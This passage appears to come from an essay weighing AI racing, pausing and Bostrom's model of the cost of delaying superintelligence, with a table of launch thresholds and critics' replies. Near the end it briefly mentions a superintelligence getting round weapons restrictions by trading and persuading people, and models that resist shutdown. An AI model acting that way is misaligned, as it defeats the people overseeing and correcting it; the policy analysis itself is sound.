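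*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers some hope that rivals might stop out of self-interest. In its model, each state chooses its best response to the other, given the chance of catastrophe and the gap between their capabilities. Above a certain level of risk, pausing becomes the better choice. The paper bases its 15% risk figure on expert surveys, which it notes are very uncertain. A government that believed the superforecasters' 0.38% could easily conclude that it should keep racing, and hostile governments are unlikely to accept each other's estimates.

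Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also argue that the harms AI already does could leave societies less able to deal with larger dangers. Disinformation and polarisation make it harder for people to agree, including on climate policy. Powerful technology companies can also resist governments. When Australia proposed making Facebook and Google pay for news in February 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country before they reached an agreement with the government. Governments might find it even harder to make a company stop training a dangerous model. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present these links as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how much they add to the risk.

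### The cost of delaying superintelligence

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, counting only people alive now. His comparison implies that during a delay, people would die whom superintelligence could have saved. In his main example, if the launch succeeded, people would live 1,400 years on average because everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch would then raise life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone was above 97%. The result depends heavily on how much superintelligence could improve medicine. If it added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average, that threshold would fall to 33%.

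Waiting may still be better than launching at once, because safety research can reduce the danger in the meantime. Each year of waiting costs the lives of about one person in 40. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to this level:

risk at launch = (death rate now − death rate afterwards) ÷ (death rate now + rate of safety progress)

The table shows the results of this formula for several rates of safety progress. For example, if research removes half of the remaining risk each year, a 20% risk falls to 10% after one year and to 5% after two.

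| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Highest risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, launching immediately is best even at a 50% risk if safety research progresses very slowly, because people would die waiting for research that hardly helps. If progress is 10% a year, the best launch time still carries a 19% chance of killing everyone, or about 1.5 billion expected deaths. In his more elaborate versions, the best wait is longer if people discount future years or dislike staking their lives on a gamble, and usually shorter if life afterwards would be much better. He expects safety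 research to advance fastest in the first months after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself, so he would rather pause then than now.

Bostrom thinks that old, sick and poor people should want superintelligence soonest, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would then make the best date for developing it earlier. On this view, the people in the headline figures, for whose sake critics object to spending on AI safety, would have the strongest reason to object to a pause.

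Poor people would probably not be the first to benefit from superintelligence. A monthly course of malaria medicine costs $1.37, and children still die without it. Bostrom could answer that superintelligence would make medicine abundant enough for everyone, but that requires confidence in politics as well as technology. Rich countries could also prevent many of these deaths now without endangering anybody.

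Haggstrom objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom calculates what would be in people's interests, but poor people may reasonably want to decide that for themselves.

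Counting future generations reverses Bostrom's conclusion, as his earlier work implies. Barnett replies that people almost never weigh the next few billion years in other decisions, which is true, but hardly any of those decisions could end humanity.

A pause in development may carry its own risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that keeps doing research while it delays further development. The research makes later work safer but exposes people to some risk, which shrinks as the laboratory learns. If that risk falls by about a tenth each month, a 12-month pause adds only as much risk as seven months at the initial rate. The pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from later development by more than it adds.

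Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong, and several would add to present suffering. A recession could leave people fighting over limited resources, and countries that accused one another of cheating on a treaty could end up in conflict. Development might also move to military projects or to less cooperative states. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a failed campaign for a pause might still do some good by bringing more money to safety research.

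### Measures that help with both, and those that force a choice

Strict pollution limits for data centres would protect people living nearby and might slow AI development a little. Better disease surveillance would catch both natural and engineered outbreaks. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system built to design medicines generated thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Defences against such weapons would be useful whether the attacker was a terrorist, an army or a misaligned AI.

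Richards and colleagues doubt that AI will cause extinction, but they want governments to keep it from controlling weapons of mass destruction, which would also make ordinary wars less dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues warn that this restriction might not stop a superintelligence, which could make money on financial markets and persuade people to help it. A temporary agreement between the United States and China could also help with both problems. Bostrom suggests that the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle. This would allow time for safety work and could ease some of the fear that drives an arms race.

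Some critics go further and argue that shared measures are enough. They say an AI catastrophe would require human recklessness, malice or bad judgement, which governments should restrain anyway, so studying superintelligence separately needs few resources. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which mistakes matter most. For example, an inspector told to prevent carelessness still needs to know whether to check the training data or the off switch.

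Some people on both sides would support a tax on AI investment, and others would oppose it. A 1% levy on $300 billion would raise $3 billion for poor people, about seven times what GiveWell directed in its 2025 financial year. It would also slow AI slightly, as Bostrom says taxes on data centres and limits on chip exports probably do. People who fear superintelligence would see the slowdown as a second benefit, but Barnett would see it as harming the same poor people who received the money.

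A long ban on superintelligence leaves much less room for compromise. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a ban protects people in poverty too, but if superintelligence would probably be safe and cure their diseases, they are among those who lose most from waiting. Smaller conflicts remain even when people agree on a rule. One law could require companies to report both discriminatory hiring software and models that resist shutdown, but an inspectorate with ten staff would still have to decide which reports to read first.
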